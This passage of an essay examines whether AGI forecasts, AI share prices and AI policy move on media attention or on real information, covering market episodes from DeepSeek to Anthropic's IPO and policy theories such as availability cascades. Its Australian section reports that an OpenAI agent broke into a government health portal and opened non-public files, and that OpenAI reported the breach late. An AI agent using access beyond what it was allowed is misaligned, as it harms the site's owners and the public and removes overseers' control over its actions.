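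But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that many people moved their dates earlier because of the report. If METR misread the evidence, those forecasts all share its error, and their agreement does not make them more reliable.

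The researcher Tom Davidson responded more selectively. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he moved strongly towards an earlier date for the automation of AI research, but only moderately towards the view that automation would cause runaway progress, because a shortage of computing power might still limit that progress. If he had been following a general mood, he would more likely have moved both forecasts equally far.

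### What would settle the question

The reversals of 2025 and 2026 fit the idea that forecasters share a mood, but they don't prove it, because good evidence can also point towards a later date one year and an earlier date the next. Some revisions are also noise. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his own numbers again and, with no news in between, decided that he was close to Lifland after all. He added that his views were not very stable.

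The movement test could show whether forecasters change their minds about AGI too much, but not why. To learn why, researchers would also need the same people to forecast nearer-term outcomes on the same day. These should include benchmark scores, time horizons and a measure of usefulness, such as the share of programming jobs that companies hand over to AI agents.

Suppose a forecaster makes her AGI date two years later after a disappointing launch but leaves her nearer-term forecasts of other measures unchanged. Either she has a new argument about how those measures relate to AGI, which she could write down, or she is reacting to the mood. If she instead lowers her forecast of how useful AI will be, the next year's results will show whether that change was right.

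Researchers could learn even more by asking forecasters before a launch. A forecaster might say that she will add six months to her AGI date if the next model is on trend. If the model is on trend and she adds two years, its score cannot account for the other 18 months. She may have learned something from using the model that its score did not capture, so researchers should compare people who have used it for real work with people who have only read about it. If both groups move their dates by the same amount, first-hand evidence of usefulness is probably not the main reason for the extra delay.

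## Have AI share prices moved on coverage or on information?

Most AGI forecasts will stay unresolved for years, but share prices are updated every trading day and the dates of AI announcements are public. For any sharp move, an investor can therefore check what information was new, what was already available, how far prices moved and whether the move reversed. The answers differ considerably across three falls that commentators blamed on AI news.

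### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 26 December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million in computing time, far less than most people thought American companies spent. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. American share prices barely moved in response. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, closed higher on 23 January than it had before the release.

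Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

By then the model was a week old and the training cost had been public for a month. Investors barely reacted to this information until it was widely discussed, and the $590 billion loss that followed looks a lot like the EntreMed case. But investors also had new information by that Monday. Engineers had spent a week testing R1 and finding that it worked, which mattered because few fund managers can judge a technical report on their own, and the app had become popular.

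The differences between companies suggest that investors were thinking about what the news meant. If AI was going to need fewer chips and less power, that was bad for suppliers and good for companies that use AI. The power companies Vistra and Constellation, which had risen on hopes of selling electricity to data centres, fell 28% and 21%, while Apple rose about 3% and Meta about 2%. Panic about AI in general would have pulled down Meta too. Vanda Research, which tracks small investors' trades, estimated that they bought about $560 million more in Nvidia shares than they sold that day, as Barber and Odean's theory predicts after conspicuous bad news.

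The size of the fall is harder to defend. Nvidia regained 8.9% on Tuesday, and by 20 February it was at about $140, which undid nine-tenths of Monday's loss. Monday's sellers had guessed that cheaper models would reduce spending on chips. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon, two of the largest buyers, announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely for AI. Those plans contradicted the sellers' guess, but they were new information, so the recovery doesn't prove that the sellers had been foolish.

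A price reversal is informative only if it comes soon, before too much else has happened. Later prices can support either answer, depending on the date chosen. Nvidia fell to $94 in early April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, and passed its pre-DeepSeek price in June. It reached a record in the autumn of 2026, but on 20 November 2026 it closed at $125.53, below its pre-DeepSeek price.

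### The MIT report, August 2025

In the summer of 2025, Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. *Fortune* wrote about the finding on 18 August. The next day the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.5%, Nvidia fell 3.5%, and Palantir, which sells data software to companies and governments, fell 9%.

The evidence behind the number was thin. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. The headline was also easy to misread. Of the organizations asked about task-specific AI tools, about 60% had looked into one, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into regular use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot got past it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) later summarized the finding as 95% of companies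 getting zero return from their pilots, which makes the success rate sound like 5% instead of about 25%. The researchers put the share of organizations that had successfully adopted general-purpose chatbots at about 40%.

Disappointment with company AI projects was not news either, since Gartner had published its low satisfaction figures that summer. Anyone who sold AI shares purely because of the 95% figure probably gave weak evidence too much weight.

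It is not clear that many investors sold because of the *Fortune* article. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. A well-known short seller had just called Palantir overpriced, and traders were waiting for a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve that Friday. The Nasdaq fell about 2.4% over three days, reached a new record in early September, and ended the year about 7% above its level before the article. In an ordinary year, it drops by 1.5% on several days. The fall was too small and brief to be good evidence that AI shares swing on headlines, though people still cite it as proof.

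### The software sell-off, February 2026

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version of its programming agent for office work. On Friday 30 January it added free plug-ins for jobs in sales, finance and law. The legal one could review contracts and sort non-disclosure agreements. On Tuesday 3 February, shares in LegalZoom fell about 20% and shares in Thomson Reuters about 16%. RELX and Wolters Kluwer, publishers that also sell legal databases, fell about 14% and 13%.

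The plug-ins consisted largely of written instructions for a model that customers could already use, so they revealed little about what AI could do. But they showed that Anthropic, which software companies had thought of as a supplier, was now offering their customers a substitute. Investors had good reason to pay less for shares in a company whose supplier was becoming a rival, although a 16% fall in one day was a large reaction to a product that lawyers had barely tried.

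On Sunday 22 February Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario written as if from June 2028, in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have collapsed. Citrini said it was not a prediction, and it contained no new data. On Monday DoorDash and American Express, which both appear in it, fell by around 7%. IBM fell 13%, but Anthropic had said the same day that its programming agent could modernize code in COBOL, an old language that ties many customers to IBM. New American tariffs announced over the weekend were also pushing the whole market down.

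Of the three episodes, the reaction to Citrini is the most likely to have been caused by attention. But an argument can be informative without containing a new fact. If an investor had never considered what happens to a delivery app when customers' AI agents compare prices for them, she would learn something from reading about it. She would learn nothing more from reading the same argument again, though, and telling it vividly doesn't make it stronger evidence.

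Some of the losses reversed quickly. On 24 February Anthropic announced partnerships with several software companies, and Thomson Reuters shares rose about 11%. But prices are a weaker test here than they were for DeepSeek. Business customers sign software contracts for a year or more, so it may take several rounds of renewals to find out whether AI agents are taking the business away. Until then, a share price that stays low could reflect either a good forecast or a lasting mistake.

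### Studies of many announcements

Any single episode has competing explanations, so researchers also average over many. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* describes an event study of S&P 500 companies by Prometeia, an Italian research firm. Prometeia listed key events in the development of generative AI since 2022, including 13 between May 2025 and February 2026. For each event, it calculated abnormal returns from five days before to ten days after, adjusting for market movements and the usual effects of company size and valuation.

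| Companies | Events from 2022 to 2025 | With events up to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | +0.37% | −0.75% |
| Financial | +0.32% | −0.33% |

Software shares at first rose on AI news, but began to fall on it at about the time that AI agents became good enough to compete with software. Investors had apparently changed their minds about who would benefit, whereas general excitement about technology should have kept the shares rising. However, the effects are small, and a researcher who picks the key events afterwards may pick those that moved prices. The event window also ends after ten days, too soon to catch most of the reversals that studies of attention have found.

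For *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025), Basnet, Elias and colleagues read the annual filings of Russell 3000 companies from 2005 to 2018 and sorted every mention of AI by hand. About 60% were "actionable", meaning the company described a concrete plan. The rest were vague or irrelevant. When a company first disclosed a concrete plan, its market value rose relative to the value of its assets. Vague mentions had no effect, and the ratio fell for companies that offered nothing concrete while their competitors did.

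This is the opposite of what happened when companies added ".com" to their names in 1998 and 1999, and it gives some support to the view that investors read past labels. Companies with concrete plans also later spent more on research and filed more patents. But the sample ends four years before ChatGPT, when mentioning AI attracted much less attention, and dot-com investors might have looked equally sensible in a study that ended in 1994.

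Polat, Cepni and colleagues (2026) studied the AI boom in *AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks*, using share prices at five-minute intervals from January 2015 to March 2026. They measured attention by how often newspapers wrote about AI, and found that this measure helped to predict the risk of a crash in technology shares, mainly when markets were normal or already risky. They attribute this to investors' fear of missing out.

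Their result is useful to someone deciding how much risk to take, but it doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of information. When a lot is happening in AI, newspapers write more about it and share prices swing more. Heavy coverage would therefore be followed by large price moves even if no investor feared missing out. To attribute the swings to coverage, researchers would need cases where coverage of AI changed for reasons unrelated to AI, much as other sensational news can crowd out people's searches for shares.

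### The case that AI shares were too expensive

None of these studies can show whether AI companies as a group are overpriced. Economists who believe the group is overpriced argue from the level of prices instead.

In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, published on 23 November, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) starts with the total value of American shares divided by GDP. At the end of September this ratio was well above its dot-com peak. Krugman notes that AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the ratio's recent rise. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, Baker (2026) put the whole market at about $80 trillion in early November, roughly two and a half times GDP, and AI-related companies at well over $25 trillion.

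Krugman considers two reasons a high ratio might be justified. AI might make the economy grow much faster, although American productivity is growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. Or AI might shift income from workers to shareholders, which has already begun. He grants both for the sake of argument, because his main objection is that the profits may not go to today's AI companies. Chinese models that anyone can download do most of what the best American models do at a fraction of the cost, and a company with close competitors cannot charge much more than its costs.

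That objection is the strongest part of his case, since it holds even if AI proves as important as enthusiasts expect. Cheap competition would pass the benefits to AI's users, as happened to some extent with air travel. The objection also fits what happened in China, where the STAR50 index of technology companies lost 40% in four months. The fall had no obvious trigger, according to *China's AI Bubble Burst* (Baker, 2026). Chinese AI was gaining world market share at the time.

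Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, uses prices to make the competition argument. His *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) reports that the leading American models cost between $10 and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is about three-quarters of a word), while the cheapest Chinese models cost well under a dollar. To earn $500 billion a year at 50 cents per million tokens, a company would have to sell 10¹⁸ tokens, enough text for about 75 trillion twenty-page papers.

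The arithmetic is right, but the comparison with papers is poor. An agent working through a large program reads and writes far more text than anyone sees, so demand for tokens could be much higher than demand for papers. Baker's claim that almost nobody has a use for the expensive models is too strong. By the end of October, 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). There is more reason to doubt whether they will still pay those prices in 2029.

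Both economists had also given warnings that came early. Benzinga's *Paul Krugman warns AI rallies driven by rate cut hopes* reported one in November 2025, and by July 2026 Krugman's *The Chips Are Down* was describing what a "quasi-bubble quasi-bursting" might look like. The Nasdaq then rose to a record in October. An investor who had acted on the first warning looked wrong for eleven months, until the index closed on 20 November below its level at the start of the year. Krugman admits he is less sure about AI than he was about the American housing bubble in 2005.

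### The case from revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). This was about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and the operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*). The company was profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Anthropic is close to breaking even while it grows, whereas many dot-com companies had losses larger than their revenue.

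However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than the company's annualized revenue of $81 billion. Anthropic needs to keep growing to meet these commitments, but it does not need another year of twelvefold growth. Baker (2026) says in *On the Money* that OpenAI and Anthropic need at least $1 trillion a year to break even, which is far more than Anthropic's commitments alone require.

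Surviving is easier than justifying a share price. In early December Anthropic was worth about $1.57 trillion. Suppose that investors want 10% a year for five years, which would take the value to $2.53 trillion, and that by then the shares trade at 25 times profit and the company keeps 30% of its revenue as profit:

required profit = $2.53 trillion / 25 = $101 billion

required revenue = $101 billion / 0.30 = $337 billion

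Revenue would have to grow by 33% a year from $81 billion. At the shares' lowest price, about ten days earlier, the same calculation gives 21%. Few companies of this size have grown by a third every year for five years, though either rate may sound modest for a company that had roughly doubled its revenue since the spring. A profit of 30% also assumes that cheap rivals don't force prices down. Reasonable people could defend either growth rate, and the difference between them corresponds to about $600 billion of the company's value.

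The economist Servaas Storm, who is more pessimistic about the industry as a whole, argues in a paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that $5 trillion of planned spending on data centres between 2026 and 2030 will not pay off, because revenue will grow too slowly and specialized chips may become obsolete within two or three years. As evidence against such rapid obsolescence, Wiblin has pointed out that customers still rent some AI chips at full capacity six or more years after manufacture, but that happened during a shortage. If companies overbuild, as telephone companies did with cable in the 1990s, old chips will be the first to go unused.

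### One forecast against the figures

On 3 July 2026 Wiblin said that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for over $200 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year. Their combined revenue had been growing for six months at an annual rate of 700%, which multiplies revenue by eight in a year and by about 2.8 in half a year.

Anthropic reached $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month. OpenAI was at about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), roughly the same as two months earlier. If Anthropic grew by 14% in each of the last two months of the year, as it did in October, it would end the year at about $105 billion, and the two companies together would be at about $155 billion.

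Different accounting methods explain part of the gap. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not, and a $70 billion figure for OpenAI that circulated in September had been adjusted to match Anthropic's method, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). With that adjustment, the total would be nearer $175 billion. With or without it, the July forecast will probably be too high by between an eighth and a quarter.

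Cotra's January forecast for December was made before the burst of growth and was much too low. Wiblin's forecast, made during the burst by extending the recent pace, looks too high. The theory of diagnostic expectations predicts this pattern, although two forecasts by different people are only an illustration. The overreaction is also mild, since anyone who had dismissed Wiblin's number as hype and assumed that revenue would stay at its July level would have made a larger mistake.

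Baker is right that growth has slowed since the second quarter, but this is misleading for the industry as a whole. OpenAI stopped growing for two months, while Anthropic grew by 14% in one month. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that growth might slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

### The fall of November and December 2026

Nvidia's market value peaked at about $5.7 trillion around the start of October. Big technology companies were already pulling the market down by 16 October, when the Nasdaq fell 2.1% in a day. On 29 October Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value after reports that its cash flow was deteriorating. The sharpest falls came in November. The table shows the Nasdaq composite's closing level and its distance from the October record of about 27,600.

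| Date | Close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 13 November | about 25,140 | 9% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% |
| 3 December | 24,773 | 10% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

The Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest technology companies, was 20% below its peak on 20 November. Nvidia had fallen for seven weeks in a row and lost 46%, or about $2.6 trillion, according to the Chinese market report *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售* (财联社, 2026). *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) reports that Oracle was down 48% for the year and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 45%.

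Journalists have to explain a fall in share prices by the same evening, and few people check the explanation later. Looking at which shares fell and when is a better way to tell whether coverage or information caused the fall.

Voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections on 3 November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links these votes to the fall two days later, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4%. Companies that supply data centres fell furthest. Nvidia lost 9.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%. The suppliers' larger losses fit this explanation well, but the timing fits less well, because on 4 November the Dow Jones index had its best day after a midterm election since 1982. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the votes meant, or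 they may have been reacting to signs that politicians in Washington would also back limits.

Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which hurts AI companies more than most. On 20 November a Federal Reserve official said she was open to raising rates at several meetings in a row. But the yield on ten-year government bonds fell on 5 November and again on 4 December, both bad days for AI shares, and on 3 December, when the shares had partly recovered, it was higher than a month earlier. Rates may have made investors nervous, but they can't account for the worst days.

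American officials were investigating how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November and had returned by early December. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, while the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. They fell nearly 8% on 4 December, after the news site Semafor reported that the company would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Nvidia then confirmed the delay and disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). The late filing was real information for investors, regardless of how much coverage it received.

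**OpenAI's flat revenue.** The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI was nearly 20% behind its internal target for the fourth quarter. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in Tokyo before the American market opened, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). AMD, a rival of Nvidia, fell by over 8% in New York, while most shares outside technology rose. Trouble in Nvidia's accounts should, if anything, help a rival, so AMD's fall suggests that investors were reacting to the news about OpenAI, a very large buyer of chips.

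These causes are all information of some kind, and together they can explain the direction of the fall and much of its pattern. But a few weeks of such news probably could not have made Nvidia worth 46% less unless the earlier price depended on almost everything going well. Baker had calculated in an earlier column that investors hoping for returns of 15% or 20% a year from Nvidia needed it to earn 25% or 30% of all corporate profits by 2036. A price that depends on such high expectations can fall a long way on modest bad news, even if coverage hasn't swayed anyone.

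### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened 34% higher, at $111.50, on 19 November. The shares fell to $73.85 the following week. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and traded at about $119 on 3 December.

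When the shares fell to $73.85, they fit the textbook pattern of attention-driven buying, in which a famous company's shares jump on the first day and lose the whole gain within a week. Ten days later, the first-day buyers appeared to have been right, or at least lucky. The company published no new sales figures that could explain a fall of a third followed by a rise of 60%. Much of the fall came while the whole Nasdaq was dropping, and part of the recovery came while it was rising, so only the difference between Anthropic and comparable companies can help show whether coverage or information moved the price.

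On 4 December, the index of chip companies fell 6.4% and Microsoft fell over 3%, while Anthropic rose more than 4% to a new high, its seventh rise in a row. If investors had just lost their enthusiasm for AI that day, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too. Weak sales at OpenAI are plausibly good news for Anthropic, its main rival, and investors seem to have treated them that way.

Some of the rise may be due to expected index buying and a small supply of shares, rather than to new information about the company. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares whatever they think of the company. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggests that this could push the price up further. The offering covered only about 7% of the company. At $83 each, $81.3 billion buys about 980 million shares, while the market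 value given on 3 December in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) implies a total of about 13.2 billion. With so few shares available, a small group of eager buyers can move the price much more easily than they could move Microsoft's.

### What would show that attention had inflated prices

A fall in prices does not prove that investors had made a mistake earlier, since prices can also crash in Pástor and Veronesi's models, where investors make no errors. If a fall were proof of hype, the rise before it would have to be proof of information, and the argument would be circular.

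The attention account makes a narrower claim that researchers can check. Among companies that received the same bad news, those that had been in the headlines more should fall further. For each company they could estimate

fall = a + b × (earlier rise in coverage) + c × (cut in profit forecasts) + d × (share of sales to data centres)

Suppose two companies make cooling equipment, and each sells 30% of its output to data centres. Newspapers wrote about one of them all year and ignored the other. After the November votes, analysts cut both companies' profit forecasts by 10%. If shares in the company with more coverage fall by 45% and shares in the other fall by 20%, coverage had probably inflated the first company's price. If both fall by 30%, it probably had not. With a few hundred companies, b would measure how much further a share fell for each extra unit of coverage.

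Researchers should interpret even a clearly positive b with care. Newspapers may have written about the famous company because it was growing faster, and shares in fast-growing companies fall further when growth disappoints. Researchers should therefore also compare the two companies' profits in the following year. If both earn about the same relative to their forecasts, the famous one had no hidden advantage that could have justified its higher price.

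Nobody has published such a study of the 2026 fall, and the figures so far give only a rough hint. Oracle and CoreWeave lost the most for the year among the companies Baker lists, though they are much less famous than Microsoft or Alphabet. Both depend heavily on borrowing to build data centres, and Baker notes that Oracle's bonds already have yields typical of a risky borrower. In this small group, weak finances seem to predict losses better than fame does.

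Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100 will provide a cleaner test, because the date is already public and joining an index doesn't change what the company earns. If its shares outperform those of other AI companies until 21 December and then lose that lead over the following weeks, buyers with no new information will have moved the price. Earlier studies of attention suggested this was unlikely for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

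## Do policymakers respond to what is covered most?

Governments tend to act on a problem while people are paying attention to it. A politician who urges patience after a frightening incident may lose votes, and nobody can profit by betting against a bad law as they can against an overpriced share. Whether acting then makes policy worse depends largely on what the attention has revealed.

### The issue-attention cycle

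The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about most domestic problems has less to do with how bad they are than with a regular cycle of excitement and boredom. The cycle has five stages:

1. A serious problem exists, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
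3. People realize that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem attracts only occasional interest, but the programmes that governments created at the height of the alarm usually survive.

Downs believed that the public worries about real problems, and that conditions are usually far worse in the first stage than by the time people notice them, so the alarm may be late rather than excessive. His example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s to fight poverty. Congress abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, continued after both had closed.

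According to Downs, the problems most likely to go through the cycle tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They also lack exciting qualities, or have lost them. Job losses from AI would fit this description quite well. AI as a whole fits less well because it keeps producing strange new incidents, so public interest may last longer than Downs would have predicted. Politicians may not be following voters in any case, since fewer than 1% of Americans called technology the country's top problem at the end of 2025.

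*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, tested part of the theory by comparing public concern with how often the US government created or reorganized agencies. This activity peaked when public concern did or immediately afterwards. The timing fits the theory, but a worsening problem could have caused both peaks.

### Availability cascades

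*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) proposes an explanation for how alarm spreads from one person to another, which Downs says little about. It builds on Tversky and Kahneman's idea of availability. The more people talk about a risk, the more easily it comes to mind and the more likely it seems, so even more people talk about it.

This continues for two reasons. People who know little about a risk reasonably take their neighbours' worry as evidence. People with doubts may keep quiet, or pretend to agree, because they don't want to seem callous, so the public hears fewer doubts than people have.

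Such a chain can depend on very small differences, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. Suppose a town has 100 people. One will protest about a risk whatever the others do, a second will join if one person is already protesting, a third will join if two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. Now suppose a second town is the same, except that the second person needs to see two protesters instead of one. There, the protest never grows beyond the first person. Opinion in the two towns is almost identical, so the size of an outcry can be a poor guide to how worried people are.

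Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. More than 200 houses were built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears about their health. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in some basements but did not consider the levels threatening.

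Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door to organize her neighbours. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency that August. Residents had been shouting "murderer" at the governor, who was running for re-election, and he agreed to move 239 families. In May 1980 *The New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that month, though scientists later rejected the study. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. Its funding had reached $13.6 billion by 1994.

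Kuran and Sunstein cite several later investigations that found no unusual health problems among the residents. They argue that the money could have saved many more lives elsewhere, since poor diet causes far more cancers than waste dumps do.

The example looks less clear now than it did in 1999. In 2011 the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found 20% to 25% more birth defects among babies whose mothers lived within two kilometres of a Superfund site before its cleanup than among those a little farther away, so the waste was probably more harmful than Kuran and Sunstein believed. The programme may still have cost more than it was worth, since Greenstone and Justin Gallagher found in 2008 that cleanups hardly raised nearby house prices. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that cascades can also do good by drawing attention to a neglected danger.

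### Their proposed remedies

Most of Kuran and Sunstein's remedies would make governments compare risks before spending money on one of them:

- A committee of Congress would rank risks and have a say over both laws and budgets.
- Agencies would weigh the costs of a new rule against its benefits, and outside scientists would review the evidence.
- A White House office would have more power to set priorities, and courts would strike down rules that clearly did more harm than good.
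- A public website would list the estimated probability of each risk and explain where scientists disagree.

The website might have helped in 1989, when an environmental group estimated that one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar, a chemical used on apples, would develop cancer by the age of six. The EPA's estimate was one in 111,000, but it came out after shops and schools had removed apples.

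Kuran and Sunstein also cautiously defend laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They admit that the threat of a lawsuit could keep people quiet about real dangers. This would be a serious drawback of applying such laws to AI, because employees are often the first to learn of a problem.

A ranking of AI risks would be much less reliable than one for chemicals. Toxicologists could test Alar on mice, but nobody has a comparable test for the chance that a future AI agent will cause a disaster, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Their suggestion to publish anonymous opinion polls alongside polls in which people give their names would be easier to apply to AI. The difference between the two would show how many people are hiding their doubts. Polling employees of the leading AI companies this way could reveal fears that they won't voice and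 scepticism about fears that everyone claims to share.

### Does coverage itself change policy?

There is very little research on whether news coverage of AI leads to more bills, hearings or spending. Counting articles and bills would not show whether it does, because a major AI advance could produce more of both.

The strongest evidence that coverage influences policymakers comes from natural disasters. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. The US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or other big news stories. Victims don't need less help during the Olympics, so the likely reason is reduced coverage.

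Researchers could study AI in the same way. They would list several hundred AI incidents, note which coincided with an election or a major sporting event, and count the hearings and bills that followed each. If those incidents led to fewer bills than equally harmful ones on quiet news days, the difference in coverage would probably be the cause.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on AI policy that comes fairly close to testing this question. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed 7,355 American state legislators. Some emails contained a story about AI, and others contained expert information. Legislators were about as likely to follow up on the stories as on the expert information. This suggests that a vivid story can get a politician's interest, but clicking on a link doesn't show that a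 legislator would vote for a law. The result also doesn't show that stories crowd out facts, since legislators followed up on both.

### The breach of an Australian health website

In mid-2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website run by the Australian government. Most reports place the breach in June, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to 18 July. The portal held only aggregate data about health spending, according to the same article. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) adds that the agent opened non-public files as well as public ones. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not believe that it had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He called the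 direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The response was large by comparison. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), one recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and the government is also weighing a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator, with what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties".

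The breach was probably not the only cause. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) indicates that the government was already taking a harder line on AI before the news came out. Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) presents the breach as adding weight to an existing campaign. Similarly, the EPA had begun drafting Superfund before Love Canal became famous. In both cases, a dramatic event seems to have sped up a policy that officials already wanted.

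Mandatory reporting is a sensible response even to a minor breach, because OpenAI did not tell the government until September. A faster warning would be useful whether or not the next agent does more damage. The case for a new criminal offence is harder to assess, because the government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Outside experts can't check whether the evidence supports the recommendations, which is the kind of check Kuran and Sunstein wanted.

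### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of the attempt spread widely on social media. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

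Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and that its cars had not hit anything. Across all its driving, Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, an 82% reduction. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, also found a large reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

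| Study | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes | 271.3 million | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The two studies count different sets of crashes, so their rates cannot be compared between rows. Hughes (2026) points out in a sceptical article, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, that human crash data are also easier to obtain than driverless data. Still, errors in the data would have to be very large for Waymo's cars to be more dangerous than human drivers on the streets where the cars mostly operate.

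California may have had good reason to respond to a popular video, because an earlier edition of Waymo's analysis compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. A car that is excellent at avoiding pedestrians in a city can still fail to recognize a closed freeway lane.

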